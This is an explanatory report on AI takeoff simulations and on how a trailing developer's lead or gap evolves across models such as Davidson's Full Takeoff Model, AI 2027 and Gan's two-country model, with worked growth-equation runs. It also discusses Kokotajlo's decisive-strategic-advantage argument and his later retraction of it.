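# Takeoff simulations with a leading and a trailing AI developer

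## What does a takeoff simulation calculate, and how can it include a second developer?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human experts. A takeoff simulation is a computer model of that period. It uses equations for how research produces better AI and how better AI speeds up research, and steps them forward from chosen starting values to calculate how fast capability rises.

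Most of these simulations follow only the developer with the most capable AI. Modellers call this developer the leader and the one behind it the follower; either can be a company, a country or a bloc of countries. Governments care about the follower because a state that restrains its own AI industry may lose its technological lead to a foreign programme (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). How serious that danger is depends on how long a lead lasts once AI does much of the research, and a simulation can calculate this only if it includes a second developer in some form.

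Models also start and end the takeoff at different points, so the meaning of a "one-year takeoff" varies between them. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, starts with an AI that does the work of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, and ends with an AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Gan's takeoff begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

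### The research loop

Every takeoff model contains some version of a loop in which AI systems do research that improves AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that turn computing power into capability. With better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, because each copy needs less computing power, and can train more skilled ones. Those researchers then improve the software again. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines.

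Chips can also be part of the loop, since AI could design better chips or run the factories that make them. According to Forethought, a research organisation, training a new top model takes about three months, printing a stock of chips with a new technology takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Software improvements therefore feed back into AI progress fastest, and several of the models hold the supply of chips fixed to isolate their effect. If AI's improvements to software make progress accelerate without more chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

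Papers define "intelligence explosion" differently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the term for any AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves it for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, and uses a milder term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for progress that speeds up without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

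I. J. Good thought the explosion would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* disputes this because ideas may become harder to find and some part of the loop may become a bottleneck. The most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as a process with two inputs, thinking and research compute, and examines how well one can replace the other. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that writes code instantly can only double the pace of research, unless it also picks better experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this reasoning to guess that making coding about 100 times faster would make AI research as a whole only about five times faster.

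Simulations often simplify by adding up all research labour into one stock, so that enough copies of a mediocre AI can stand in for a good one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats having more researchers and having better ones as separate channels, and argues that the slower of the two sets the pace.

### The quantities in the models

Takeoff simulations usually represent software improvement as a gain in efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same test scores with half the chips, software efficiency has doubled.

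Research compute is the computing power a developer spends on experiments and on running AI researchers. A developer with 100,000 chips that uses 60,000 to serve customers and train its next product has 40,000 left as research compute. Research doesn't necessarily speed up in proportion to research compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability.

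Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Ten times the training compute and three times the efficiency give thirty times the effective compute. A follower with a third of the leader's training compute would need algorithms three times as efficient to match the leader's effective compute.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI improves software as much as five weeks without it. The comparison holds only at a given level of technology, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. A company with a multiplier of 10 moves ten times faster than it would without AI at that moment, but not necessarily ten times faster than it did years earlier, when there were easier discoveries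 left to make.

The calendar time for a step is the time human researchers would need, divided by the multiplier. A step that would take them three years takes about seven months at a multiplier of 5. Because the multiplier rises along the way, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate it at each milestone, and their simulation calculates the values in between.

The last quantity is r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling the effort quadruples efficiency if r = 2 and raises it by about 41 per cent if r = 0.5.

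The value 1 is the dividing line once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort per month then grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much new effort as the doubling before it, but the AI researchers now get through 2^r times as much work per month. The new doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the previous one:

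- At r = 2, the doublings take 8 months, then 4, then 2.
- At r = 1, they take 8 months every time.
- At r = 0.5, they take 8 months, then about 11, then 16, and progress slows although AI does all the work.

In Forethought's wording of the same test, progress accelerates if output more than doubles when input doubles. Taken literally, the series at r = 2 reaches infinite efficiency after 16 months. Real software must have a limit, so a modeller also has to decide how much further it can improve.

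### Uncertain inputs

Many of these inputs are guesses. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, acknowledges that only some parameter values in its later *AI Futures Model* (2025) are based on data and that the rest come from intuition. Modellers have two standard ways to deal with this.

A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times, with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges for each run, and records the spread of results. For example, Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 such runs of the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson designed and Epoch AI coded.

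A sensitivity analysis varies one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model with 8. It varies each of the 8 in turn while drawing the others at random.

Both methods cover only what the modeller has put in. If a model has one developer, running it 10,000 times produces 10,000 paths for the leader and none for the follower. The stated ranges matter as much as the number of runs, since a range that is too narrow makes results based on a guess look more certain than they are.

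### Two measures of a lead

The clock-time lead is the number of months between the leader reaching a given capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's at one moment, stated as a ratio or as years of progress at a given rate. People use "lead" for both, but during a takeoff one can be small while the other is large.

Suppose a leader's software efficiency doubles every six months until 1 January and every month after that, and a follower traces the same path six months later. On 1 January the leader's software is twice as efficient as the follower's. By 1 July the leader has doubled its efficiency six more times, while the follower has only just reached the leader's January level. The leader is still six months ahead in clock time, but the capability gap has grown from 2 times to 64 times. Measured in progress at the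 old rate, the gap has grown from six months to three years.

Conversely, if the follower somehow kept the gap at a factor of 2 throughout, its delay would shrink from six months to one, because the leader would by then need only a month to double.

Which measure matters depends on the use. A leader that wants to pause and test its AI for safety needs months, and a 64-fold capability gap gives it few of them if the follower is advancing just as fast. A government worried about what a rival's AI could do on a particular day would look at the capability gap.

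Gan adds catch-up time, the time a follower would need to reach a leader that had stopped. Catch-up time can be longer than the clock-time lead. In Gan's baseline, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up, because much of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas, and these run out as the gap closes. Gan took both figures as inputs from a worked example by AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence for either number.

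The models also measure gaps in different units. Gan scores capability on an index from 0 to 1 and subtracts one score from the other. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses logarithms of ratios and focuses mainly on the gap in income per person. A large income gap between two economies need not mean an equally large gap between their best AI systems, because Sytsma's economies also differ in how widely they deploy AI and how much capital they have.

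### Three ways to include a follower

A modeller can give the follower its own equations. Gan does this for a following country, whose progress comes partly from its own research and partly from spillover, meaning progress by the leader that reaches the follower through publication, copying, hiring or theft. Sytsma writes equations for the differences between two economies in technology, deployment and hardware. These show whether the economies converge or diverge, but not how advanced either one is. With equations of this kind, the lead is an output that can grow, shrink or vanish depending on the inputs.

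The modeler still has to choose the coefficients. Gan sets the strength of the follower's own research and of the spillover so that the follower starts six months behind and has the twelve-month catch-up time. These choices determine the share of early progress that comes from spillover, which Gan labels as implied by the model and not directly measured. Sytsma runs the model over wide ranges instead of using single estimates, which makes the results less dependent on any one guess but doesn't establish which part of the range is realistic.

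Another approach treats the follower as a delayed or weakened copy of the leader. The modeler takes a simulation of a single developer and shifts its path by some number of months, as in the January example. The lead in clock time then stays constant because the modeler assumed it would. The growing capability gap follows from that assumption and the leader's acceleration, but the calculation doesn't test whether a real follower would keep pace.

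A somewhat more informative method is to simulate the trailing developer as a weakened copy of the leader, by running the same model again with, say, a third of the computing power. Comparing the two runs shows how the lead changes over time. Epoch AI and AI Futures Project both offer web versions of their models in which anyone can change the inputs. The original and weakened runs don't interact, so unless the user adds spillover by hand, the trailing developer neither learns nor steals anything from the leader. This probably makes the trailing developer look slower than it would be.

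The remaining option is to set the follower's position by judgment in a written story. *Takeoff Forecast* defines its progress multiplier for "the leading AGI project" and simulates only that project. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can.) The Chinese follower appears only in the narrative of AI 2027, as DeepCent, a fictional company used to avoid singling out a real one. DeepCent stays within a few months of the American leader because, in the plot, China steals the leader's model.

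Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast helped space out the story's milestones, but that it served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning, and they did not work it out first and then copy it into the story. A scenario like this can include theft, politics and panic, which are hard to capture in equations. The lead it gives one developer is still an opinion about what is plausible, not a result of the simulation published alongside it.

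The table assigns each of the six models to one of these approaches. Four of them do not simulate a follower. The entry for the Full Takeoff Model is based on a summary by AI Futures Project, which describes a single chain of calculation from the share of research tasks that AI automates to one figure for effective compute, with no rival developer. AI Futures Project also describes the estimates by Davidson and Houlden, which Forethought cites, as a model of AI improving its own capabilities without additional compute.

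| Model | What the simulation covers | How a follower enters |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | A leading and a following country | Own equation |
| Sytsma (RAND) | Two economies | Own equations, written for the gaps between the two |
| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson) | One frontier, no separate developers | Not in the model; only as a delayed or weakened copy |
| Software intelligence explosion estimates (Davidson and Houlden) | One path of software progress | Not in the model; only as a delayed or weakened copy |
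| AI 2027 and its takeoff forecast | One developer, the leading project | Not in the simulation; placed in the story by judgment |
| AI Futures Model | One AI project | Not in the model; only as a delayed or weakened copy |

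## What happens to a lead in the simplest simulation of two developers?

The simplest way to simulate two developers is to run the same growth equation for both, giving the follower a later start or less compute. The example below is this report's own and uses round numbers, so its results show how a lead behaves under these assumptions but don't forecast how long a real one would last.

Both developers have AI that does all of their research, and neither gets any new chips. Each developer's software improves at the rate

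g = g0 × k^λ × S^(λ(1 − 1/r))

- **S** is software efficiency, with the leader's level at month 0 set to 1. At S = 10, the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers.
- **g** is the growth rate of S per year, compounded continuously.
- **g0** is the leader's growth rate at month 0. The runs use 2.77 a year, at which software doubles every three months.
- **k** is the developer's research compute divided by the leader's, so it is 1 for the leader.
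- **λ** (lambda) sets how much the pace of research rises when more researchers work at once. The runs use 0.5, so four times as many researchers only double the pace.
- **r** is the returns to software research. The runs use 2, well above the dividing line of 1, so progress accelerates.

With these values the exponent on S is 0.25. Software that is 16 times as efficient therefore improves at twice the original rate.

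### Where the equation comes from

The form comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) apply to AI. In Jones's model, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of new ideas, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent λ represents this effect, and a second exponent, β, represents how much harder ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

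With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model does not accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates from the history of software and AI algorithms that are consistent with this. AI changes the result because the number of researchers becomes compute multiplied by S. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives a growth rate proportional to compute^λ × S^(λ − β). Setting r = λ/β then gives the equation above, and r keeps its earlier meaning as long as research effort grows at a steady rate.

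Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defends this kind of relationship by arguing that a discovery usually improves software by some percentage, while each further discovery takes more work. The costs of transistors and solar panels followed a similar pattern for decades, falling by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled. The paper concedes that most of this evidence is indirect and that another relationship might fit AI better.

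The same paper estimates that software efficiency doubles roughly every six months before full automation, and guesses that the doubling time would fall to a month or two soon afterwards. The simulations here use three months, which is between the two. They also use r = 2, the top of the paper's rough range of 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of hardware, so they show a fast takeoff.

### Run 1: an identical follower three months behind

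In Run 1, the follower has the same compute as the leader and follows the same equation, but reaches every level three months later. Its software efficiency at month 0 is 0.53.

| Month | Leader's software | Follower's software | Leader's advantage | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 1.9 times | 3 months |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1 | 2.1 times | 3 months |
| 6 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 times | 3 months |
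| 9 | 18.8 | 5.5 | 3.4 times | 3 months |
| 12 | 113 | 18.8 | 6.0 times | 3 months |
| 15 | 3,142 | 113 | 28 times | 3 months |

The follower's column is the leader's column moved down one row. The time a developer needs to get from one software level to another depends only on those two levels and its speed at each point between them. Two developers with the same equation need the same time to get between any two levels, so the delay between them stays constant.

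The clock-time lead remains three months for any values of g0, λ and r, but the capability gap depends on them. With r = 0.5, progress slows down, and the leader's capability advantage falls from 2.3 times at month 0 to 1.4 times at month 12. With r = 1, the advantage is 2 times throughout.

The lead stays constant only because nothing in the equation depends on the calendar date. If both developers received a large shipment of chips on the same date, the follower would get the extra chips at an earlier stage of its development than the leader, and the delay would shrink. Public discoveries have the same effect.

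S measures efficiency, so an advantage of 28 times means the leader gets 28 times as much AI labour out of each chip. Its AI isn't necessarily 28 times as clever. Forethought makes this point about the whole family of models, which it says describe an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. It suggests that the models may understate progress, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

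### Run 2: a follower with half the compute

In the next case, the follower again reaches the starting level of 1 at month 3, and continues from there with half the leader's research compute. Because λ is 0.5, it progresses at about 71 per cent of the leader's pace at any given level of software, so each stretch of progress takes it 41 per cent longer.

| Software level | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Clock-time lead |
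|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 0 | month 3 | 3 months |
| 10 | month 7.6 | month 13.7 | 6.1 months |
| 100 | month 11.8 | month 19.7 | 7.9 months |
| 1,000 | month 14.2 | month 23.1 | 8.9 months |
| Infinity | month 17.3 | month 27.5 | 10.2 months |

The last row shows when the equation "runs away", which is when S becomes infinite. The leader takes 17.3 months to get there. The follower takes 41 per cent longer, which adds about seven months to the original three-month lead.

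The capability gap widens much faster than in Run 1. The leader's software is 18 times as efficient as the follower's at month 12 and 212 times as efficient at month 15.

The delay caused by the follower's smaller share of compute depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If software doubled every month at the start instead of every three months, the leader would reach the runaway point in under six months. Having half the leader's compute would then delay the follower by only about 2.4 months, bringing the total delay to 5.4 months. A leader's extra compute therefore gains it less time in a faster takeoff, even though its software advantage at each level of progress is no smaller.

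The equation also leaves out the compute that experiments need, and a compute shortage could slow the follower more than it does in the simulation. However, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments over time.

### The ceiling on software

No real system reaches infinity. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed amount of hardware can do, and to reach zero at that limit. Nobody knows how far the first fully automated research systems will be from the limit. Forethought doubts that they will be close, since humans are presumably just the first species intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible.

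Suppose software progress stops abruptly at a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting level. The leader reaches the ceiling at month 14.2, when it is 15 times ahead of the follower in Run 1 and 86 times ahead in Run 2. The gap then narrows because only the follower is still improving, and it closes after another three months in Run 1 and 8.9 months in Run 2. The follower in Run 2 still has half as many chips as the leader, so even with equal software it runs half as many AI researchers.

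A ceiling makes the software advantage temporary, but it doesn't undo anything the leader did with it. An 86-fold advantage that takes nearly nine months to disappear might give the leader enough time to build more chips, sabotage a rival or sign a treaty from a position of strength, none of which the equation includes.

Training time is another obstacle to a runaway. The equation lets every improvement feed back into research at once, but a developer may have to spend weeks or months training a new model before it can benefit. Forethought shows that software can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time between an improvement and its use in research shrinks towards zero fast enough. If training always takes at least, say, a week, progress may still accelerate enormously, but there is no runaway point. The finite rows of the Run 2 table are therefore a better guide than the last row.

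### Run 3: a follower that copies

Run 3 gives the follower from Run 2 access to the leader's methods six months after the leader first uses them, and lets it use these or its own, whichever are better. Its delay grows as before until it reaches six months, around month 13, and then stops growing, because the follower can always adopt the methods the leader was using six months earlier. The capability gap is still 167 times in month 15, compared with 212 times without copying. The six-month limit does not hold if the methods require more compute than the follower has. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, a forum post, suggests that a follower could even overtake the leader by using the leader's newest model to build the next one, without paying for the earlier models. Commenters replied that developers would probably keep their best models for internal use, though one thought it likely that someone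 would steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) represents both possibilities by giving each developer its own feedback loop and adding separate links for transfer between developers. In its scenario of closed laboratories, where little passes between them, the leading laboratory's loop starts just strong enough to sustain itself, and the loops of the other two start below that point.

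### Kokotajlo's soft-takeoff argument

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, used a similar comparison in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) to argue that a single project could end up dominating the world even if AI progress were gradual and spread among many developers. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take over the world if it chose to. Kokotajlo started from a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo put the chance that one AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30 per cent or more.

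His argument begins with the claim that, several times in the past 300 years, one country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

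Kokotajlo next set out to show that a project could keep its lead. He imagined projects that produce innovations and decide whether to publish or hoard them. Each can use its own hoard and everything that is public. The project with the largest hoard has the most to build on, so its hoard grows fastest. It pulls ahead of each rival without having to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

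England passed laws to keep its early industrial inventions at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would guard its technology better, because a company leaks less than an entire economy and has to keep its secrets for only a few years. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took another four years to build its first bomb.

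He later withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. A hoard of 90 ideas gives a three-year lead when a rival gains 30 ideas a year, but a lead of only about four months when the rival gains 300 a year. To keep a three-year lead while everyone speeds up tenfold, the leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas.

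Kokotajlo's review compares two cases. In the first, which is Run 1, all projects hoard everything, like identical cars accelerating onto a motorway one after the other. The distance between the cars grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at full speed. In the second, the leading project makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public research, which acts like a wind pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows a little, while the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

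### How the review fits the runs

Run 1 can be extended to include public discoveries that reach both developers immediately. The leader improves exactly as before, but a fixed share of its growth rate now comes from its own research and the rest from these discoveries. The follower gets the same public contribution and does its own research at whatever pace its software allows. The results at month 15 are again original calculations for this report.

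| Leader's growth from its own research | Leader's advantage at month 15 | Clock-time lead at month 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent (Run 1) | 28 times | 3 months |
| 30 per cent | 3.0 times | 0.7 months |
| 10 per cent | 2.2 times | 0.5 months |

With a 10 per cent share, the advantage rises only from 1.9 to 2.2 times, while the clock-time lead falls from three months to about two weeks. This matches the description in Kokotajlo's review.

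The disagreement between the original argument and the review is therefore mostly about where the follower's progress comes from. In Run 1 the follower makes all its progress alone, so the delay stays constant. The delay shrinks when public discoveries reach both developers immediately. In Run 3 the follower also learns from the leader, but only after six months, and the delay settles at six months instead of shrinking towards zero. The review's warning that the delay shrinks automatically applies to progress that both sides share as it happens, and much less to secrets that take a long time to leak. The warning doesn't apply when the leader has more compute, because in Run 2 the follower falls further behind in clock time while both accelerate.

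In the review, Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage and that such leads are common, but he gave up the claim that the leader would probably keep such a lead. In a reply to comments, he agreed that the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. On that view, even Run 1 could end in dominance, because the leader's software advantage reaches a factor of 28 even though its lead in clock time doesn't grow.

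He also guessed that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the table, such a leader has only a threefold advantage in software at month 15, but that figure assumes the follower's research is as good as the leader's was at the same level. If the follower relies entirely on public discoveries, the same 30 per cent share gives the leader an advantage of about 21 times. The guess is much more plausible for a leader whose rivals mostly wait for others to publish than for one with a rival that could do the same research three months later.

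## What does the compute-centric Full Takeoff Model imply for a trailing developer?

The Full Takeoff Model has no second developer. But it includes many factors that the single equation behind Runs 1 to 3 leaves out, such as investment, chip production, the wider economy and the years in which AI can do only part of the research. Its main output is the length of the takeoff, which matters to a trailing developer because a one-year lead is a much bigger advantage in a six-month takeoff than in a sixteen-year one.

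Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run an AI in place of every person who does the task. The definition doesn't require anyone to deploy the AI, and Davidson expects deployment to lag behind in most of the economy.

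He admits the 20 per cent mark is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving could take AI past 5 per cent, and AI might already have transformed the economy by the time it reaches 50 per cent.

### From training compute to automated tasks

The first input is the amount of compute needed, with 2020 algorithms, to train an AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's median estimate is 10^36 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), against about 3 × 10^24 for the largest training run he had data on. The model measures progress in effective compute and assumes that today's general approach would work at a large enough scale.

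The second input is the "effective FLOP gap", which is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20 per cent of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he finds anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

The evidence on the size of the gap is weak and mixed. People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests, and extrapolating a long way from that relationship suggests the gap is a factor of about 100. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it a factor of about 100,000. If some jobs require AI to learn from tasks that last months instead of seconds, the gap is larger still. But it may be smaller because partly automating a job is hard, so an AI that can usefully take over a fifth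 of the work may already be close to one that can take over all of it.

The next step is to calculate how fast developers cross the gap. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

- the efficiency of the software
- the number of FLOP a dollar buys
- the number of dollars spent on the run

Davidson assumes that investment jumps once AI can readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, a moment he calls "wake-up". After that, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on chips doubles about every three years. Both growth rates add to the growth rate of the compute used in the largest run.

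AI also speeds up the crossing before it can do every research task. Suppose it automates a share x of them. Human researchers move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the remaining tasks limit how much this helps. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the total gain can't exceed 1/(1 − x)³. Research therefore becomes 1.25 to 2 times as fast when AI automates 20 per cent of tasks, 2 to 8 times as fast when it automates half, and 4 to 64 times as fast when it automates three-quarters. These gains are somewhat smaller in the full model, which also accounts for equipment and experimental compute that neither people nor AI can replace.

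Faster research and higher economic output both make the next training run larger, which automates more tasks.

### The gap divided by the speed

A set of slides by Davidson, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, reduces all this to one division.

| Case | Gap, in factors of ten | Speed, in factors of ten a year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 years |
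| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

The median speed is a little above the rate of the preceding decade, when effective compute in the largest runs grew about tenfold a year. About half of that growth came from higher spending. Davidson expects spending to contribute less during the takeoff and algorithms to contribute twice as much as before, because AI will help improve them.

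The full simulation gives a similar answer. With a gap of four orders of magnitude and no help from AI, Davidson's simplest calculation gives a takeoff of eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment lengthens it to about twelve, and adding AI's contribution to research and growth shortens it to five. The Monte Carlo simulation has a median of 2.9 years. Takeoff takes less than 0.8 years in a tenth of runs and more than 12.5 in another tenth, so the aggressive and conservative cases in the slides are both in the tails.

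### What moves the result

Davidson and Epoch AI also ran a sensitivity analysis, moving each input from its conservative to its aggressive value. Davidson ranks the most important inputs for the length of takeoff as follows:

1. the compute needed to train AI that can do everything
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much faster research goes when research effort doubles
4. the returns to software research, r, for which his best guess is 1.25
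5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how far the tasks AI can't yet do hold up research
7. how far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run

Epoch AI calls this analysis superficial, and the ranking doesn't measure each input's effect in years. In other runs of the model, lowering the median training requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP cuts the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 6.1. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. It also means the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so a developer can cross much of the gap just by buying or renting more of them.

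The gap ranks second and also has a large effect. If the calculation leaves out AI's help, narrowing the gap from four factors of ten to two cuts the takeoff from eight years to two or three. AI's contribution to research and growth shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

In his Astral Codex Ten review of the model, Scott Alexander described trying Epoch's web version. He could easily change the date of full automation but had trouble removing the explosion. It disappeared when he made additional researchers nearly useless or used the preset of conservative values. He thought the settings needed to prevent it didn't match what economists observe elsewhere, though he acknowledged that 100 million AI researchers would be an unusual workforce.

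### Objections to the model's structure

Published criticism of the model focuses less on these inputs than on how the code combines them. The code sets the thresholds for 5, 10 and 50 per cent automation by spacing them in proportion to the gap between the 20 and 100 per cent thresholds. Raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks to 1,000 times Davidson's estimate, without changing the 20 per cent threshold, therefore lowers the requirement for 5 per cent automation to about a twelfth of its previous value. This makes wake-up come roughly two and a half years earlier.

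That result is odd. The spacing has some basis, since tasks that are close in difficulty above the 20 per cent mark may well also be close below it. But another reasonable spacing, which leaves the early thresholds unchanged, lengthens the takeoff in this example from about 8.6 years to 11.

A broader objection is that the model's results may not hold in the real world. Davidson's companion post to the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, concludes that a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier if the difficulty of full automation stays the same. This follows when a user changes only the gap. In reality, whatever makes the gap wide might also make AI a poor substitute for human researchers, and full automation could then come later. Varying the simulation's inputs can't rule this out, because it doesn't show which input values occur together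 in reality.

Davidson's model includes some correlations between inputs. He acknowledges that it omits training data, assumes that capability improves continuously, and uses what he calls hacky assumptions about investment instead of modelling why anyone invests. The last limitation matters for a race because one developer's spending depends on what its rivals do.

### Which values are out of date

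Davidson's numbers are from early 2023. He estimated that investment in AI software and hardware was tens of billions of dollars a year and that the AI market was worth $10 billion to $100 billion, and inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks. Both dollar figures are far too low today. In the median Monte Carlo run, wake-up comes in the second half of the 2030s. When Alexander wrote his review, he already thought a date of about 2034 was much too late, and the investment boom since then has proved him right.

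His assumed pace of software progress also looks slow. He chose a deliberately cautious doubling time of 2.5 years, whereas Forethought later estimated about six months. In the fastest 1 per cent of Monte Carlo runs, AI could automate all cognitive work before the end of 2025, which did not happen.

The model's assumption about how much AI can already automate is also out of date. Davidson redrew most of the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or more than 5 per cent of AI research. The second limit makes little sense now that AI companies leave much of their coding to AI. The limits had narrowed the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude, so relaxing them would probably lengthen the takeoff, while faster software progress would shorten it. Higher investment would make the takeoff come sooner, but it would also use up some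 of the room for larger training runs that the shortest simulated takeoffs depend on.

The three-year median is therefore a 2023 result, not a current forecast, and AI Futures Project has since built a successor to the model. The calculations for a trailing developer rely on the relationship between the gap, the speed and the length of takeoff, which doesn't depend on the old values.

### Where a second developer would fit

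Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their inputs are the world's labour, capital and compute, and automation depends on a single "biggest training run". The size of that run is global spending on compute multiplied by the share spent on the run. None of the equations represents a particular company or country. Davidson uses "lags" to mean delays in deploying AI and in moving workers to other tasks, not the gap between developers.

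All software research in the model improves one stock of software, and the largest training run uses all of it, so in effect every discovery reaches the leader immediately. If developers keep their discoveries secret instead, each can build only on its own research and whatever leaks, and even the leader would probably advance more slowly than in the simulation.

Taken literally, these assumptions give the follower the same algorithms and chip prices as the leader, so it could be behind only because it spends less. A developer whose training run is a third of the size of the leader's is about half an order of magnitude behind in effective compute. At the slides' speeds, it reaches the leader's present level after about 3 months in the aggressive case, 4 months in the median case and 11 months in the conservative one. These figures and the follower's other results below are not Davidson's.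 As in Run 2, a given advantage in compute gives a shorter lead when progress is faster.

The web version can't do this calculation directly. Lowering the share of chips in the largest run makes the leader smaller as well, so automation, economic growth and chip progress all slow down. A real follower, by contrast, could keep buying the better chips that the leader's AI helped to design.

### A follower one year behind

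The other simple option is to treat the follower as a delayed copy of the leader, as in Run 1, but with a lag of one year. The next table applies this to the three cases, using the model's spacing of thresholds to convert effective compute into automated tasks.

| Length of takeoff | Follower's position when the leader reaches full automation | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
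| 0.5 years | Its takeoff starts six months later | about 30 times |
| 2.7 years (median case) | 1.7 years into its takeoff, able to automate about two-thirds of tasks | 20 times |
| 16 years | 15 years into its takeoff, able to automate about 95 per cent of tasks | 3 times |

The first row assumes that effective compute grew tenfold each year before the takeoff. The model's thresholds are so close together in this row that the follower's AI can automate almost nothing on the day the leader's can automate everything. Critics object to that spacing, which accounts for some of the contrast. The order of events doesn't depend on it, because a follower a year behind can't start a six-month takeoff before the leader has finished its own.

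In the sixteen-year takeoff, the same delay makes little difference. The trailing developer's AI can do nearly everything the leader's can, and that developer would catch up at any point if it had three times as much compute.

The middle row is the hardest to judge because the division assumes a constant speed, while the full simulation accelerates. Davidson reports a median doubling time for software of 1.2 years two years before full automation, and 0.2 years one year before. Even if the doubling time got no shorter after that, the leader's software would double five times in the final year and end up 32 times as efficient as the follower's. The constant-speed calculation gives only about a sixfold gain from algorithms over the same year. It therefore overstates the gap early in the takeoff and greatly understates it at the end.

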